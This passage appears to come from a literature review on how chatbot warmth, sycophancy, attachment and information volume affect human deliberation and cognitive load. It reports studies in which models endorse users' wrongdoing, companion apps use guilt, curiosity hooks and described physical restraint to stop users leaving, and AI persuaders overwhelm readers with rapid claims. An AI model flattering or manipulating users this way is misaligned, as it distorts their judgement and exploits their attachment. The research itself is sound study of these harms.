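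In *AI Chatbot Anthropomorphism and Consumer Decision-Making*, Zhang and Abdullah (2026) come closer than most researchers to studying the mental process by which emotional engagement affects judgement. In three experiments with 832 people, they varied how human-like a chatbot seemed. People felt psychologically closer to a more human-like chatbot and had more emotional trust in it, and this trust was associated with following its recommendations with little analysis. The estimated indirect effect through closeness and trust was 0.18 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.13 to 0.24).

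Human-like design could also make people think harder. When a very human-like chatbot gave inconsistent cues, people became uncertain about it and examined its recommendations more closely. A chatbot that seems caring but misses the point of a message may prompt more scrutiny than a plainly mechanical one, from which users expect less.

These results support part of the worry, with two reservations. First, Zhang and Abdullah varied how human-like the chatbot was but only measured closeness and trust, and they acknowledge that trust could make people feel closer rather than the other way round. Human-likeness also includes things like names and humour, so varying it does not test warmth alone. Second, relying on a chatbot without much analysis is not always a mistake. In their experiments, the effect of reliance on decision quality depended on how well people could tell when the chatbot's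 advice deserved trust.

### Flattery and agreement

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them excessively. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found it in all kinds of personal advice. Across 11 models, AI endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49 per cent more often than people did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had ruled against the writer of every post, but the models took the writer's side in 51 per cent of cases on average.

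Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people to test the effects of such replies. In two, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of these disputes and read a reply that either endorsed their behaviour or agreed with the community's verdict. In the third, 800 participants recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it over eight rounds with a chatbot that was either sycophantic or not.

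Sycophantic replies made people more convinced that they had been right, by 2.07 and 1.55 points on a seven-point scale in the imagined disputes and by 1.03 in the real ones. People were also less willing to apologise, change their behaviour or otherwise repair the relationship, by 1.34, 1.04 and 0.49 points respectively. The effects were smallest in the most realistic case, where people had lived through the conflict and knew the other person. Participants nonetheless rated the sycophantic replies as better and were keener to use that model again.

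Each experiment compared a chatbot that took the user's side with one that didn't, so it is hard to say how much of the gap comes from flattery and how much, if any, comes from the other chatbot persuading people that they had been wrong. A group that received no advice would help to separate these two effects. The results do show that the kind of chatbot people use affects whether they reconsider their own conduct.

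Warmth does not seem to explain the effect of sycophancy. One experiment also varied whether the reply sounded friendly and human or neutral and machine-like, and this made no significant difference to people's judgements or their willingness to make amends. Telling people that the reply came from an AI system instead of a person made no significant difference either. But sycophancy had a stronger effect on people who saw the adviser as more objective. This suggests that they treated the reply as an impartial opinion on their case, and so as a reason to believe they were right.

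If that is what happened, people may have deliberated as much as ever, but with worse information. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported an exploratory analysis that supports this reading in the paper's preprint, which has the same title. Sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person in the dispute or their perspective. A user could think hard about such a reply without considering the other person's side. However, the researchers measured people's judgements and intentions, not how much or how well they had thought.

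*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI (2026)* gives a mathematical account of how a careful thinker could go wrong in this way. Suppose a user tells a chatbot what they believe, and the chatbot replies with examples that fit the belief whether or not it is true. A rational user who takes these examples as fresh evidence will update their confidence by Bayes' rule:

p(h | d₀, …, dₙ) ∝ p(h | d₀) × p(d₁ | h) × … × p(dₙ | h)

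Here h is a hypothesis, d₀ is what the user knew at the start, and d₁ to dₙ are the chatbot's examples. The rule multiplies the user's initial confidence in h by the probability of each new example if h were true.

Suppose a man thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a colleague dislikes him. He describes his week to a chatbot and mentions his suspicion. The chatbot picks out three incidents that look like snubs, and he considers each one twice as likely if she dislikes him. His odds rise from even to 8 to 1 (2 × 2 × 2), a probability of about 89 per cent. But the chatbot would have found three apparent snubs in almost any week, so they should hardly have changed his estimate.

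The man's arithmetic is correct, and he may have thought about each incident at length. His mistake is to assume that the chatbot chose the incidents without regard to what he already believed. Thinking longer about the same three incidents would not help him, but asking for evidence against his suspicion might. Sycophancy could therefore damage judgement even if steps 2 and 3 of the argument are false.

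Experimental evidence partly fits the mathematical account. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions (2026)*, people with an initial leaning worked on tasks that had correct answers. Talking to a sycophantic chatbot widened the gap in confidence between people with opposite leanings. An ordinary chatbot narrowed it, although the narrowing was no longer significant after the analysis allowed for differences between people and between tasks. The mathematical account predicts greater confidence in a first guess, but people might also become more confident because agreement is pleasant, or because it makes them feel they can stop thinking.

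*How AI sycophancy shapes learner autonomy in digitalized learning* found that learners who saw their AI tutor as sycophantic had less control over their own studying, depended more on AI and had less autonomy as learners. Those who felt that the tutor challenged them showed the opposite pattern. These are only associations, and students who already prefer not to be challenged might look for an agreeable tutor or lead their tutor to agree with them more.

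### Attachment over weeks

Attachment takes time to form, so experiments with single conversations reveal little about it. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, followed 2,028 UK adults who talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers, several of them at the AI Security Institute, directly adjusted one model's internal activity to make five versions, ranging from a cold, formal one that behaved like a tool to a "relationship-seeking" one that joked, expressed feelings, claimed experiences of its own and showed an interest in the user's life. They also randomly assigned people to discuss either personal and emotional topics or UK policy.

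At first, people found the relationship-seeking versions more engaging than the tool-like ones by 11 points on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the difference had shrunk to 4 points, as people tired of the relationship-seeking versions and came to like the tool-like ones more. But people became more attached to the relationship-seeking versions even as they enjoyed them less. Over the same month, they grew sadder about their conversations ending, and this "separation distress" increased faster with the relationship-seeking versions, which raised it by about 6 points on average.

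The rise in distress came mainly in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access to the chatbot, so it may partly reflect the end of the trial rather than a steadily deepening bond. Even so, Kirk and colleagues classed 23 per cent of participants as wanting the chatbot more while liking it less, and estimate that relationship-seeking behaviour produces one extra case of this pattern for every 23 people exposed to it. This behaviour had no detectable benefit for emotional or social health. The effects were strongest with a moderately relationship-seeking chatbot, because the most extreme version put people off.

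The trial did not test deliberation directly, but two of its results are relevant. Relationship-seeking versions of the chatbot raised reliance by 2.7 points, on a measure that included acting on the chatbot's advice and wanting to discuss problems with it. Discussing emotional topics raised reliance by 8.6 points, a larger effect than that of the chatbot's relationship-seeking behaviour. People also rated the relationship-seeking versions as no more helpful than the tool-like ones, and these ratings did not change significantly over the month. This suggests that attachment did not simply override people's judgement, which would be expected to make them overrate the usefulness of a chatbot they were sad to leave.

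However, rating a chatbot sensibly is easier than resisting its advice. A better test would have the chatbot give some plainly bad advice in the fourth week and measure whether attached users were slower to notice. The trial did not include such a test, which would need careful safeguards. The evidence therefore shows that chatbots can create attachment within a month, but not that attached people think less carefully.

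### When the user tries to leave

A company can exploit a user's attachment when the user wants to stop. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines how companion apps respond when users say goodbye. These apps offer chatbots as friends or romantic partners, and most make more money when people use them for longer. The researchers had GPT-4o play the user in short chats and then say goodbye, 200 times on each of six apps. Across five of the apps, 37.4 per cent of the replies used emotional pressure to prolong the conversation, with rates ranging from 13.5 per cent on Chai to 59 per cent on PolyBuzz. Some replies tried to make the user feel guilty, some hinted at something the user would miss, and some described physically holding the user back. The sixth app, a wellness service called Flourish, never produced such a reply.

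To test whether a chatbot's reply to a goodbye can keep people talking, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults chat with one for 15 minutes and then send it a goodbye message. When the chatbot replied with an ordinary farewell, people stayed for another 16 seconds on average and sent 0.2 further messages. When it said it wanted to tell them one more thing before they went, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. When it tried to make them feel guilty by saying it existed only for them, they stayed for 42 seconds. In a later experiment, the hint about one more thing worked as well after 5 minutes of conversation as after 15, so this tactic did not depend on a bond with the chatbot.

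Curiosity explained much of the response to the hint, while anger led people to send more messages, often to tell the chatbot off, without staying longer. Enjoyment did not keep people in the conversation, and the researchers found no sign that guilt did. One participant who received the guilt-inducing plea replied, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol". The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that continued. In about 75 per cent of them the person repeated that they wanted to go, and in 43 per cent the person was polite about it.

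Some tactics also made people think worse of the app. In a further experiment, 1,137 people each read one of these exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app, from 0 to 100. The average was 46 after a neutral farewell, 70 after the guilt-inducing plea and 74 after a message about grabbing the user's arm. The hint about one more thing scored 43, which was not significantly different from the neutral farewell, even though people rated it as more manipulative. A company that watched only for complaints would therefore have little reason to remove it.

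De Freitas and colleagues call all of these tactics manipulative, but whether they are depends on what manipulation is. Their results are mixed evidence about deliberation. Waiting a minute to hear what someone has to say is ordinary curiosity, and most people who kept writing still knew that they wanted to leave. They stayed partly out of politeness, a habit that may well involve little thought, but it delayed their decision without changing it. The delay also did them little harm, because the researchers had told them when to say goodbye and were paying them for their time. At two in the morning, a few more minutes would take away some of the sleep that the woman with insomnia needs and give the chatbot another chance to mention the treatment.

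## Cognitive load: does AI persuasion overtax people?

Step 2 of the argument is that emotional, flattering or personalised content from a chatbot raises people's cognitive load, though a chatbot could produce such content without doing so. Psychologists have several ways to measure load, but they have hardly used them on people whom an AI system is trying to persuade. The case for overload therefore rests mostly on indirect evidence about how much information persuasive chatbots supply.

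A high load is not always bad for deliberation. Cognitive load theory, which the psychologist John Sweller developed in the 1980s to explain why some teaching fails, separates three sources of load. Intrinsic load comes from the difficulty of the material, extraneous load from poor presentation, and germane load from the effort of building an understanding. If the woman with insomnia adds up the instalments and compares the total with the price of another treatment, her load goes up because she is deliberating. Step 2 requires load that interferes with deliberation, so a researcher who finds that a message raised load still has to find out whether it overwhelmed people or made them think.

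### How researchers measure load

Researchers most often measure cognitive load by asking people about it. Many use the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire completed after a task. Hart and Staveland's *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)* drew on 16 experiments, from simple mental tasks to aircraft simulations. People rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance. Only the mental demand rating comes close to what step 2 is about, and a single total mixes it with others such as time pressure and frustration. *Investigating the Task Load* (2025) cites a similar warning from Kosch and colleagues, who argue that a combined score can hide the separate factors and that the scale was not designed for research on how people use computers.

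A rating given at the end of a conversation cannot show when load rose. Someone who got confused by a chatbot's fourth reply and stopped trying to follow might remember the conversation as easy. *Eye Tracking and AI-Generated Content* points out that such reports depend on what people noticed, remember and are willing to say. Matthews and colleagues (2019) raise the more basic possibility that workload ratings describe how people see themselves and are only loosely related to their brain activity.

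Researchers can also add a second task, such as pressing a key whenever a tone sounds, while people read. Slow or missed responses suggest that reading leaves them little spare capacity. This tests capacity during reading, but the tones add load and, like other distractions, may change how persuasive the message is. A missed response may also only mean that the person chose to ignore the tone and keep reading.

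Pupils widen slightly when people think hard. According to *Cognition in the cockpit*, mental activity changes their diameter by 0.1 to 0.5 millimetres, while light can change it by several millimetres. A brighter screen could easily hide the effect of a difficult argument. Emotional arousal also widens pupils, so their size is a poor measure of how much mental effort an emotional appeal requires. If a distressing story enlarges people's pupils, the cause could be the distress, the mental effort or both.

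Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Higher cognitive load usually goes with stronger theta waves (about 4 to 7 cycles a second) at the front of the head and weaker alpha waves (8 to 13) further back. Mihić Zidar, Klug and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Workload and Agreement From EEG During Spoken Dialogue With Conversational AI*, tried to detect this pattern in people talking to a voice assistant. They first trained a program to distinguish each person's EEG during mental subtraction from their EEG at rest. It was correct 68 per cent of the time for one of the two participants and 81 per cent for the other. Both then took part in a spelling contest run by the assistant, with words ranging from "book" to "antidisestablishmentarianism".

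The program's estimates of load tended to rise over the ten rounds, but the trend was significant for only one of the two people. The words got harder as the session went on, but tiredness may also have contributed to the rise. The method might one day show which reply in a conversation taxed someone most, but two people are far too few to establish that it can.

Different measures can also produce different results for the same conversation. In *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents* (Pilli and Nallur, 2026), 1,100 people talked to a chatbot before making a decision. Some answered easy questions, such as whether they liked pop music. Others compared four musicians whose fees and ratings the chatbot defined in terms of one another. To work out the fourth musician's fee, they had to remember the third's, which depended on the first's. People given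 the harder conversation rated its mental demand much higher (3.28 against 1.97) and took longer to make the decision that followed.

The chatbot had clearly made people work harder. Yet within the harder conversation, ratings of mental demand correlated only weakly with how well people remembered the details (0.105), explaining about 1 per cent of the variation. People who remembered more reported slightly more demand, perhaps because they had tried harder. *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (2026), which gives the same average ratings, found a correlation of 0.156 between mental demand and response time. A study that relies on one of these measures could therefore miss a difference that another would show.

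### Direct evidence

No published experiment appears to have compared cognitive load in people randomly assigned to tailored or emotional persuasion by an AI system with load in people assigned to a plainer version. The closest experiments each lack an essential part of this design.

Pilli and Nallur randomised cognitive load, but their chatbot followed a script, did not try to persuade anyone and did not tailor what it said. They made the conversation hard on purpose, so their study shows that a chatbot can overtax people but not whether persuasive chatbots do. The extra load had no detectable effect on people's preference for whichever option they already had, which is relevant to step 3.

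Wei and colleagues, whose chatbot adapted to participants' heart rate and pupil size, had the equipment to test directly whether persuasion increased cognitive load. However, they used the pupil readings only to guide the chatbot, and they measured its effects on persuasion and emotion, not load. In every conversation, participants also had only 50 seconds to answer each message, with a flashing red light to show the limit. Even if the readings had suggested strain, the time limit could have caused some of it.

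*Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) describes an experiment that measured mental demand during group discussions with and without AI. The AI either produced counterarguments or mediated for a dissenting member. Average mental demand was 3.44 without AI, 3.75 with AI counterarguments and 3.83 with AI mediation. These increases are small, about a fifth of the standard deviation between individuals (roughly 1.8), and could be due to chance. If the extra demand is real, it might be a good sign, because counterarguments give people more to think about.

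The best evidence on tailoring comes from a pilot study that did not involve persuasion. In *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had 13 people answer certification questions about business software with an AI assistant's help. For one set of eight questions, but not the other, the assistant tailored its explanations to the person's expertise, giving novices step-by-step detail and experts brief, technical answers. With the tailored assistant, people rated mental demand slightly higher (5.31 against 5.00) and effort slightly lower (4.38 against 4.53), but the sample is too small to conclude much from either difference.

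With the tailored assistant, people said they had worked out the answer from its response in 35 per cent of cases, compared with 18 per cent with the ordinary one. They were also less likely to say that the assistant had simply told them the answer. Tailoring may have given them more to reason with, although these differences too could easily be due to chance.

Surveys offer larger samples but weaker evidence. Bai (2026), in *Algorithmic academic framing in AI-driven smart libraries*, surveyed 328 students at three Chinese universities about library systems that recommend reading. Students who felt the system tailored its resources to their needs were less likely to say it overwhelmed them (correlation −0.34). Step 2 predicts the opposite, but Bai did not vary the tailoring. Students who find the system easy to use may get better recommendations from it, or may just rate it favourably on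 everything.

A randomised experiment can also contain evidence of this weaker kind. In *How AI-Generated Content Shapes User Trust*, Liu and Lu (2026) showed 617 students an AI-generated video about a time-management method. They randomised whether the video carried an "AI-generated" label and whether the picture was sharp, but not cognitive load. Students who found the video more demanding said they had thought about it less carefully and relied more on surface impressions, but they gave all these answers in one questionnaire after watching. A bored student might have given the same answers without being overloaded.

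There is even less research on emotional content. The experiments on emotional petitions, flattery and goodbye messages recorded what people felt, believed and did, but not how much working memory they had left. A sad story could take up working memory if people keep returning to it, or it could take up little because it is very easy to follow. Both possibilities are guesses until someone measures load during such a conversation.

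### The volume of information

The strongest indirect case for overload is that persuasive chatbots produce a lot of information very quickly. In their 2025 experiments on political persuasion, Hackenburg and colleagues measured claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes in one conversation. They found 466,769 claims in about 91,000 conversations, with GPT-4o doing most of the counting. In a check of the method, GPT-4o's counts had a correlation of 0.87 with those of professional fact-checkers.

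Models that made more claims were generally more persuasive. Across rhetorical strategies, the average correlation between claim density and persuasion was 0.76, but the plausible range was wide (0.05 to 0.99) because there were so few strategies to compare. Each additional claim was associated with 0.30 percentage points more attitude change. When told to use facts and evidence, the most persuasive instruction, one version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation on average, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions.

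These figures do not isolate the effect of the claims, because an instruction to use evidence may also make a reply better organised or more confident. Other results suggest that claims account for only part of the persuasive effect. Choosing replies with the reward model made open-source models 2.32 points more persuasive but added only 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30 points a claim, the extra claims would explain about 0.35 points of that gain.

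*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports a later experiment that directly limited how much a model could say. It compared AI systems with human persuaders in written conversations about UK policy, and participants were not told which kind of partner they had. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had each reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. These debaters had each spent about eight hours on paid research and could win up to £1,000, but the AI systems still moved people 6.0 points further. The debaters wrote 54 words per reply on average and took about 95 seconds, while the AI systems wrote 294 words and replied in under a second.

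In the next experiment, 43 of the debaters returned after about eight hours with a coaching tool. They could talk to the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions and see what it would have said at any point in their past conversations. The AI still beat them by 4.1 points. The researchers also slowed some of the AI systems to the debaters' pace, with replies of about 55 words after a wait of about 92 seconds. These systems made roughly 12 claims per conversation instead of 37, and their estimated advantage over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points (confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). The restriction did not shorten conversations, which averaged 6.4 turns with it and 6.5 without.

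The restriction changed both length and speed, so the experiment does not show which mattered. The number of claims cannot be the only factor. Coaching led debaters to make 1.6 more claims per conversation, an increase of 54 per cent, which implies a total of four or five. These debaters were as persuasive as the slowed AI systems, which made 12. Still, across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, claim density accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in average persuasive effect. It also predicted which human persuaders did better.

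Overload seems plausible because people had little time to consider each claim. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes, so 37 claims means one every 23 seconds. Six replies of 294 words take more than seven minutes to read at 240 words a minute, a typical speed for adults. That leaves under seven minutes to think about the claims and write six messages. With 12 claims, there would be one every 70 seconds, and six replies of 55 words take less than a minute and a half to read. These figures are approximate because the 14-minute median covers conversations with human persuaders as well as AI. People had to wait for the humans to type, so conversations with the unrestricted AI may have been shorter and the claims even closer together.

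### Why this does not show overload

The large amount of information did not necessarily overload participants, because they were reading text and could set their own pace. A 294-word reply takes about 75 seconds to read, and the system ended a conversation only if one side was inactive for four minutes, so participants had time to check a figure against an earlier one. Those in a hurry could skim, which would reduce the load but leave many of the 37 claims unconsidered.

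Hackenburg and colleagues suggest three reasons why more claims might persuade people more, and say that their data cannot distinguish between them. One is that each claim adds a little. If so, a careful reader with plenty of capacity would also be more persuaded by 37 claims than by 12, as a jury might be by more evidence. Another is that a longer list is more likely to include the point that matters most to a particular person, such as the effect of a housing policy on her rent. She could think hard about that claim and ignore the other 36.

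Finally, people might treat the number of claims as a sign that the case is strong. This would be a peripheral cue in Petty and Cacioppo's sense, and it comes closest to the worry about overload. But people can rely on this cue without being overloaded, because they do not care about the topic. The number of arguments can also matter more to people who are thinking about the message, as it seemed to in Chaiken's first experiment.

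AI systems might also persuade people by overloading them, making claims too fast for people to examine or think of objections. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that long, rapid messages may have given people less chance to counterargue, and warn that a stream of claims could leave people "drowning in information". However, their main results include no measure of load, and a follow-up months later gave some reason to doubt that the AI systems had persuaded people through shallower thinking.

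Other results from the same experiments are hard to interpret. Slowing the AI systems down lowered people's ratings of the systems' arguments, and of how much they had learned, by about 12 points on a 100-point scale, and lowered their enjoyment by about 6 points. People who felt overwhelmed by the faster systems would probably not have enjoyed them more, but people can be overloaded without realising it, and can feel they have learned something when they have not. AI's advantage over human persuaders was larger among people who knew little about the issue (7.0 points) than among those who knew more (5.4 points). This could be because unfamiliar material takes up more working memory and so overloaded them, or because they had more to learn.

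To help separate the explanations, researchers could give everyone the same 37 claims in the same words but let one group read them a few at a time, with pauses between. If the claims persuade people by overloading them, the pauses should weaken the effect, especially when the claims are poor. The pauses should make much less difference if the claims persuade because each adds a little evidence. Researchers could use a second task or a rating of mental demand to check whether the pauses reduced load.

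### How hard AI arguments are to read

The wording of AI arguments might also make them taxing. In *Large Language Models are as persuasive as humans, but how?* (2024), Carrasco-Farré compared arguments written by people and by language models, using data from an experiment with 1,251 participants. The AI arguments were about as persuasive but had more complex grammar and vocabulary, so they should have taken more effort to read. They also used more moral language but did not differ significantly in emotional tone.

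This evidence concerns an earlier generation of models. Carrasco-Farré estimated effort from features of the text, such as its lexical and grammatical complexity, and did not measure it in readers. Educated readers may hardly notice a long word that would stop others. A user or company can also change the complexity of a model's writing with one sentence of instructions, so the style of models in 2024 is weak evidence of how hard a persuasive chatbot has to be to read. Even if the AI arguments did demand more effort, the results do not show that this made them more persuasive. The extra effort may have put off readers whom a plainer version would have won over.

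### When AI makes thinking easier

Outside persuasion, people often find that AI reduces mental effort. *Cognitive ease at a cost* (Stadler, Bannert and Sailer, 2024) randomly assigned 91 university students to research nanoparticles in sunscreen with either ChatGPT or Google. Students using ChatGPT reported lower cognitive load but gave weaker reasons for their final recommendation. Google users had to find, compare and reconcile several sources, and some of that effort seems to have helped them understand the question.

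Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) reported a similar contrast in *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, this time using EEG. They had 54 people write essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no help. Signals from different parts of the brain were most strongly connected in people who wrote unaided and least connected in those who used ChatGPT. The study could not show that AI damages the brain, though many news reports treated it as proof of this. Critics including Stankovic and colleagues have questioned its small sample, EEG analysis and reporting of results. Weaker connectivity is also unsurprising when a chatbot has done much of the writing. The study is modest evidence that people who used ChatGPT did less mental work on the essay, but it is of little use for judging what happens when people read an argument.

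Chatbots do not always reduce cognitive load. *The Keyhole Effect* (2026) describes a 2022 controlled experiment by Nguyen and colleagues in which people found a chatbot more demanding than a menu for the same tasks, because they had to work out what to type. By contrast, *The Influence of Prior Discourse on Conversational Agent-Driven Decision-Making* (2025) cites a study in which a chatbot reduced the load on people learning a new software product. What the chatbot replaces probably matters a great deal, since typing a request is more work than pressing a button but less than reading a manual. The 2025 paper also recommends short replies to limit load, but the most persuasive systems in the debating experiments did not write them.

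Cognitive load can also vary widely between people using the same system. *Precision Proactivity* (2025) tracks load through the transcripts of people who used ChatGPT for a difficult financial valuation under time pressure. Participants chose how to use ChatGPT and were not assigned to different versions, so its answers could have caused a heavy load, or people already under a heavy load could have needed more answers.

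A chatbot can also reduce load by tailoring its messages. It can leave out what the user already knows, choose familiar examples and answer only the objection she has raised. In Sweller's terms, this should cut extraneous load, and it could free working memory for deliberation, which is why teachers adapt their explanations to a class. But a persuader could use the same method to spare people the work of comparing alternatives, and they might not realise that alternatives exist.

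Information that feels easy to understand can discourage scrutiny. Processing fluency is the term for this feeling of ease. *Subjective Knowledge and AI Privacy Risks* (Paalimäki and Munnukka, 2026) summarises earlier research suggesting that people tend to make quick assessments when information feels fluent, and may overestimate how well they understand it. The paper's pilot, with 86 people, compared text and voice versions of an AI assistant. The voice version did not feel significantly easier to process, but people who were given it thought they understood AI assistants better than those given the text version did. The pilot is too small to establish why, but it suggests that people can become more confident in their understanding without the information feeling significantly easier to process.

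Ease may also explain the case of the woman with insomnia better than overload does. The chatbot had done the searching and left her almost nothing to work out, so if she bought the treatment without thinking, the more likely reason is that the message made the decision feel easy.

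## Do people stop deliberating?

Step 3 of the argument is that cognitive load leads people to decide automatically. Psychologists have studied the effects of load for about fifty years, mostly without AI. There is little evidence that persuasive chatbots overload anyone, but step 3 would still matter for users who are under load for other reasons, such as a crying child or a long form to fill in. People might also stop deliberating for reasons unrelated to load. Newer experiments with AI show some signs that people think less, mainly because they find AI easy to rely on.

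### What load does to judgement

In the early 1970s, many psychologists thought that distracting people made them easier to persuade, because it kept them from thinking of objections. Petty, Wells and Brock argued in 1976 that the effect should depend on how good the message was. They had students listen to a recorded message about tuition fees, with arguments that were either easy or hard to rebut, while noting where an X flashed on a screen. The X flashed often for some and rarely or never for others. As distraction increased, the weak arguments became more persuasive and the strong ones less so.

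Distraction made the weak message more persuasive, which suggests that distracted students failed to notice its flaws. If distraction had only made them miss parts of the recording, both messages should have become less persuasive. The result is good evidence for a version of step 3.

Later work found that distracted people also relied more on the feelings a message aroused when they judged what it recommended. When experimenters gave people more time to think, distraction no longer changed how much the strength of the arguments mattered, and feelings had less influence. An emotional message could therefore have more effect on someone who is already distracted, even if the message itself is not taxing.

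In *You can't not believe everything you read* (1993), Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone proposed the bolder idea that people believe a statement in the course of understanding it, and that rejecting it is a separate step. If this step takes mental capacity, people busy with another task should go on believing things they know to be false. Participants read crime reports aloud as the text crawled across a screen, in colours that showed which statements were true and which were false. The false statements made the crime seem worse in one report and less serious in another. Some participants also had to search a stream of digits for the number 5.

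Everyone then recommended a prison term of up to 20 years. According to *Do We Believe Everything We're Told?*, an essay about this research, participants who only had to read recommended an average of 7.03 years when the false statements made the crime seem worse and 6.03 years when they excused it. Those who also searched for digits recommended 11.15 and 5.83 years. The extra task widened the gap from one year to more than five, even though everyone could tell from the colours which statements to ignore.

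This result has not held up well. Pantazi, Kissine and Klein (2018), in *The Power of the Truth Bias*, adapted the experiment for French-speaking students. In their first version, 74 students listened to the reports, with one voice reading the true statements and another the false ones. Half also had to count every form of the verb *avoir* ("to have"). Counting worsened their memory of the reports but did not make the false statements more influential. The gap between judgements of the two criminals was 0.48 standard deviations for students who counted, compared with 0.57 for those who only listened.

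A second version, with 43 students, was closer to the original and used coloured text and a search for digits. Load again made no significant difference to the influence of the false statements, although their influence was numerically larger under load (1.35 standard deviations against 1.00). The sample was small, and students responded correctly to only about 18 per cent of the digit displays, so some may have partly ignored the extra task. Together, the two versions still cast doubt on the large effect reported in 1993.

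In both versions, false statements influenced even the students who had no distracting task. Pantazi and colleagues conclude that people are biased towards treating what they hear as true, whether or not they are distracted. Their later experiments suggest that this bias is stronger when the statements form a connected story than when they appear as a list. A chatbot usually connects its claims into an argument, so its users could accept false ones even when they are paying attention.

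People under load may not firmly believe the false statements they mark as true, either. Most of these experiments make participants choose between "true" and "false". When other researchers let people under load say that they were unsure, the bias towards believing disappeared, which suggests that at least some participants had been guessing. Outside the laboratory, a person who is unsure can often wait to decide, unless someone is pressing for an answer.

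In the best-known experiment on choice, as opposed to belief, Shiv and Fedorikhin (1999) asked students to memorise a two- or seven-digit number and then, on the way to another room, choose between chocolate cake and fruit salad. When the real food was in front of them, 63 per cent of those remembering seven digits chose cake, compared with 41 per cent of those remembering two. The difference almost disappeared when students chose from photographs, which suggests that memory load mattered only when the temptation was vivid.

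The cake experiment is limited evidence. Each group had only a few dozen people, and a demanding memory task may make choices more random, which would pull any preference towards 50 per cent. Other experiments with memorised numbers have had mixed results, even for simple arithmetic. Kessler and Meier (2014) describe a study of charitable giving in which memory load had a large and significant effect. When they repeated it with the same protocol and the same pool of participants, the effect did not appear. They suspected that the original result depended on where the task came in a session of unrelated studies. An effect that depends on the order of tasks in a laboratory may not carry over to someone using a chatbot at home.

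Cognitive load can reduce scrutiny, and the best evidence for this comes from distraction experiments. But its effects on belief and choice are less reliable than the famous examples suggest. In all of these experiments, the load came from a separate task rather than the message, so they do not show that a demanding message has the same effect.

### How to test scrutiny of an AI persuader

The 1976 experiments provide a better test of deliberation than asking people whether they thought hard. A researcher can vary both load and the quality of the arguments, then measure how much quality matters:

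scrutiny = effect of strong arguments − effect of weak arguments

Suppose a chatbot argues for a new railway line. Its strong case moves undistracted readers by 12 points on a 100-point scale and its weak case moves them by 2, so the scrutiny score is 10. If distracted readers can't tell the two cases apart, each might move them by 7 points, and the score falls to 0.

In this example, average persuasion is 7 points with or without distraction. A researcher who measured only the average would conclude that distraction made no difference, even though it eliminated people's ability to tell good arguments from bad. A researcher could also see the average fall and wrongly conclude that people had lost some of this ability. If distraction cut the effects of good and bad arguments to 11 and 1 points, people would be slightly harder to persuade but just as able to tell the two apart.

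No published experiment appears to have used this test with an AI persuader. The test would not be hard to run, because a language model can write strong and weak cases of the same length and in the same tone, and separate judges can check that they differ in quality. Researchers could also test whether tailoring, warmth or flattery reduces scrutiny by using each in place of the second task. If a warm chatbot's weak arguments persuaded people nearly as well as its strong ones, and a neutral chatbot's did not, that would be direct evidence that warmth reduces scrutiny. The existing experiments provide less direct evidence.

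### Arguing back less

One such sign is that people raise fewer objections when they think they are talking to a machine. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments by Tomaino and Jung in which participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. The researchers told some participants that their partner was a chatbot and others that it was another participant. In both cases, a language model wrote the replies and was instructed to argue against the participant's initial opinion. People who believed they were talking to AI argued back less and changed their minds more.

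In pilot studies, people rated AI as harder to persuade than a person. Many said this was because AI could not really hold an opinion, or because its position was fixed in its programming. Tomaino concludes that people argue less with AI because they see little point in trying to change its mind, and that this leaves them more open to its arguments.

The same kind of model wrote the replies in both groups, so better arguments cannot explain why the supposed chatbot persuaded people more. It may have done so because people raised fewer objections, but this is less certain. People may also expect a chatbot to be better informed or more neutral than a stranger, which could make them both argue less and agree more. To separate these explanations, researchers could ask participants in both groups to write down objections. If the difference in persuasion then disappeared, the lack of counterarguing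 would be the likely cause.

Counterarguing is also only part of deliberation. Someone who objects out loud may be defending a position or trying to win, and may give the other side's reasons little thought. Someone who sees no point in winning could listen more fairly. On a question like when to exercise, it seems sensible to drop a half-formed opinion after hearing a decent argument. It would be more worrying if people also let a bad argument pass because they saw no point in objecting. Counting objections cannot distinguish these cases, but the scrutiny test could.

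This effect cannot explain all of AI's persuasive power. In the debating experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI systems won even though nobody told participants which partners were AI. Some participants may still have guessed.

### Adopting the AI's answer

The most striking evidence that people think less when using AI comes from experiments in which the AI was not trying to persuade anyone. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) define "cognitive surrender" as adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which a person hands over part of a task, for example to a calculator, but keeps thinking about the problem.

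Participants received seven puzzles like the bat and ball problem, each with a tempting wrong answer. Most could consult a version of GPT-4o built into the survey as often as they liked. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short explanation each time. The analysis covers 1,372 people and 9,593 answers.

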